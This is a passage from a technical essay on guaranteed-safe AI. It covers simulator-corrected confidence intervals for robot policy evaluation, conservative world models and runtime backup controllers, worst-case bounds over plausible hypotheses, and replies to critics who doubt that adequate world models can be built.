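If the simulated average is 0.80 and the real scores are 0.06 lower on average in the paired environments, the estimate is 0.74. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the simulator is, and Badithela and colleagues construct a confidence interval around it that is valid for any sample size.

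A bad simulator widens the interval. The method gives a narrower interval than real tests alone only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores themselves. When the two kinds of score have equal variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues used a physics simulator to help evaluate a policy that was trained to pick up a tomato and tested on other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired real and simulated tests, 700 extra simulations and a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated results, the width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Matching this with real tests alone would have taken over 25% more of them. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving in real tests was over 20%. When they left out that policy's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the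 simulator no longer reduced the number of real tests needed.

The relevant correlation is between a policy's real and simulated results in individual environments. The 0.989 correlation reported by Jeon and colleagues is between the average real and simulated scores of different policies. A simulator could rank every policy correctly without predicting which kitchens a particular policy will fail in.

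The guarantee also requires the extra simulations to represent the same environments as the real tests. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and took the extra simulated ones from a separate collection of 3D models, after removing those with no real counterpart, so their interval relies on a judgment that the two collections are alike. They also caution against control variates, a competing method that estimates the correlation from the same data. In their tests, that method's intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulations.

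*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction with a simulator that reconstructs real scenes in 3D. The method could also use a learned video model, provided that each real test has a simulated counterpart.

These methods help measure a moderate failure rate but not certify a very low one. If the policy passes in 60 real environments and in all of their simulated counterparts, δ is at most 7.4% with 99% confidence. The real passes alone give the same bound, as with the 30 real mornings in the eighth section.

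### Conservative models

Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect world models to be exact, and they want the model to include its own uncertainty. They doubt that a model of human behavior could be both accurate and interpretable, so they suggest using nondeterminism for people. The model gives a set of possible behaviors without probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for each of them.

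In a kitchen, the model might allow a person to move in any direction at up to two metres per second. It does not have to predict where the person will go, and the guarantee holds as long as nobody moves faster. But a robot that must be safe against every such movement may be unable to carry a hot pan while anyone is nearby. Interval MDPs are pessimistic in the same way.

The designer can combine the two kinds of uncertainty by sampling whatever has a credible distribution, such as room layouts and floor conditions, and taking the worst case over people's behavior within each sampled kitchen. The certificate then means that, in all but a fraction ε of kitchens, the policy is safe whatever people do within the stated limits.

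If the world model can be wrong in ways that no set covers, the guarantee weakens with time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − e)^n. Keeping this bound above 0.9 for 10,000 steps requires e to be about one in 100,000 or less. The world models in the studies above have not been shown to be nearly that accurate.

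They also propose monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, a trusted backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. This can protect against a wrong certificate, but only if the contradiction appears before the harm.

### Bounding harm over every plausible hypothesis

Dalrymple and colleagues favor learning a posterior over possible world models because many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. Computing the posterior exactly is usually intractable, so they suggest training neural networks to draw approximate samples from it.

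Sampling can miss an unlikely hypothesis that happens to be true. The engineer in the seventh section, who gave a slippery floor a 0.1% chance, will usually obtain a certificate of ε = 0.01 from 459 draws, but the certificate gives no protection if the real floor is slippery.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the framework, and several co-authors have proposed bounding harm over all plausible hypotheses instead of sampling them. The designer allows an action only if its risk is acceptable under the worst hypothesis that remains plausible given the data.

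The calculation is short when there is a list of hypotheses, each with a prior probability. The posterior of the true hypothesis equals its prior multiplied by the ratio

P(data | true hypothesis) / P(data),

where P(data) is the average over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. If the data come from the true hypothesis, the inverse of this ratio has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/α with probability at most α. The posterior of the true hypothesis therefore stays at or above α times its prior with probability at least 1 − α. A standard extension of Markov's inequality shows that this holds at all times during data collection, so the designer can keep checking.

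The owner in the seventh section has a single floor and believes that v is 0.002 with probability 98% and 0.05, a slippery floor, with probability 2%. With α = 0.01, the slippery floor stays plausible until its posterior falls below 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. After five safe crossings, its posterior is 0.0017, still above this limit. The average risk of falling on the next crossing is only about 2%, but the risk under the worst plausible hypothesis is 40%, so the robot should not yet cross unprotected. After ten safe crossings, the posterior is about 0.00015, and the owner can rule out the slippery floor. If the floor were slippery, ten safe crossings would happen only 0.6% of the time.

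Unlike a scenario certificate, this bound doesn't leave out a fraction ε of hypotheses. But it requires the true hypothesis to be on the list, and the designer needs a lower limit on its prior probability. The designer must also find the worst plausible hypothesis, which is easy with two floors but may be very hard when each hypothesis is a large neural network. If the search stops before finding it, the bound will be too low.

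### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

Critics of the framework doubt that we can learn anything about the real environment from such a certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss one version of this objection, that the world may be too complex, for example because of chaotic dynamics, for anyone to build a sufficiently accurate model even in principle. They give three replies.

They first point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. This is true if the designer estimates the uncertainty correctly. But the guarantee can become too weak to use, for example when a conservative model keeps the robot out of any room with people in it.

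Their second reply is that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. This shows at most that the world can be predicted well enough to make a plan work. A verifier must also predict side effects that the planner has no reason to consider. An AI system's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that people can't inspect, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that people can audit.

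Finally, they argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the real world, and that a world model makes these assumptions explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. This is an advantage over an informal safety case, but a video model largely lacks it because its assumptions are encoded in billions of weights.

The objection matters more when the specification involves more of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues list near-term applications that need no complex world model, including computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted locations, and DNA synthesizers that provably can't produce certain pathogens. A synthesizer that checks each order against a fixed list of forbidden sequences needs almost no model of the outside world, although somebody still has to decide which sequences belong on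 the list.
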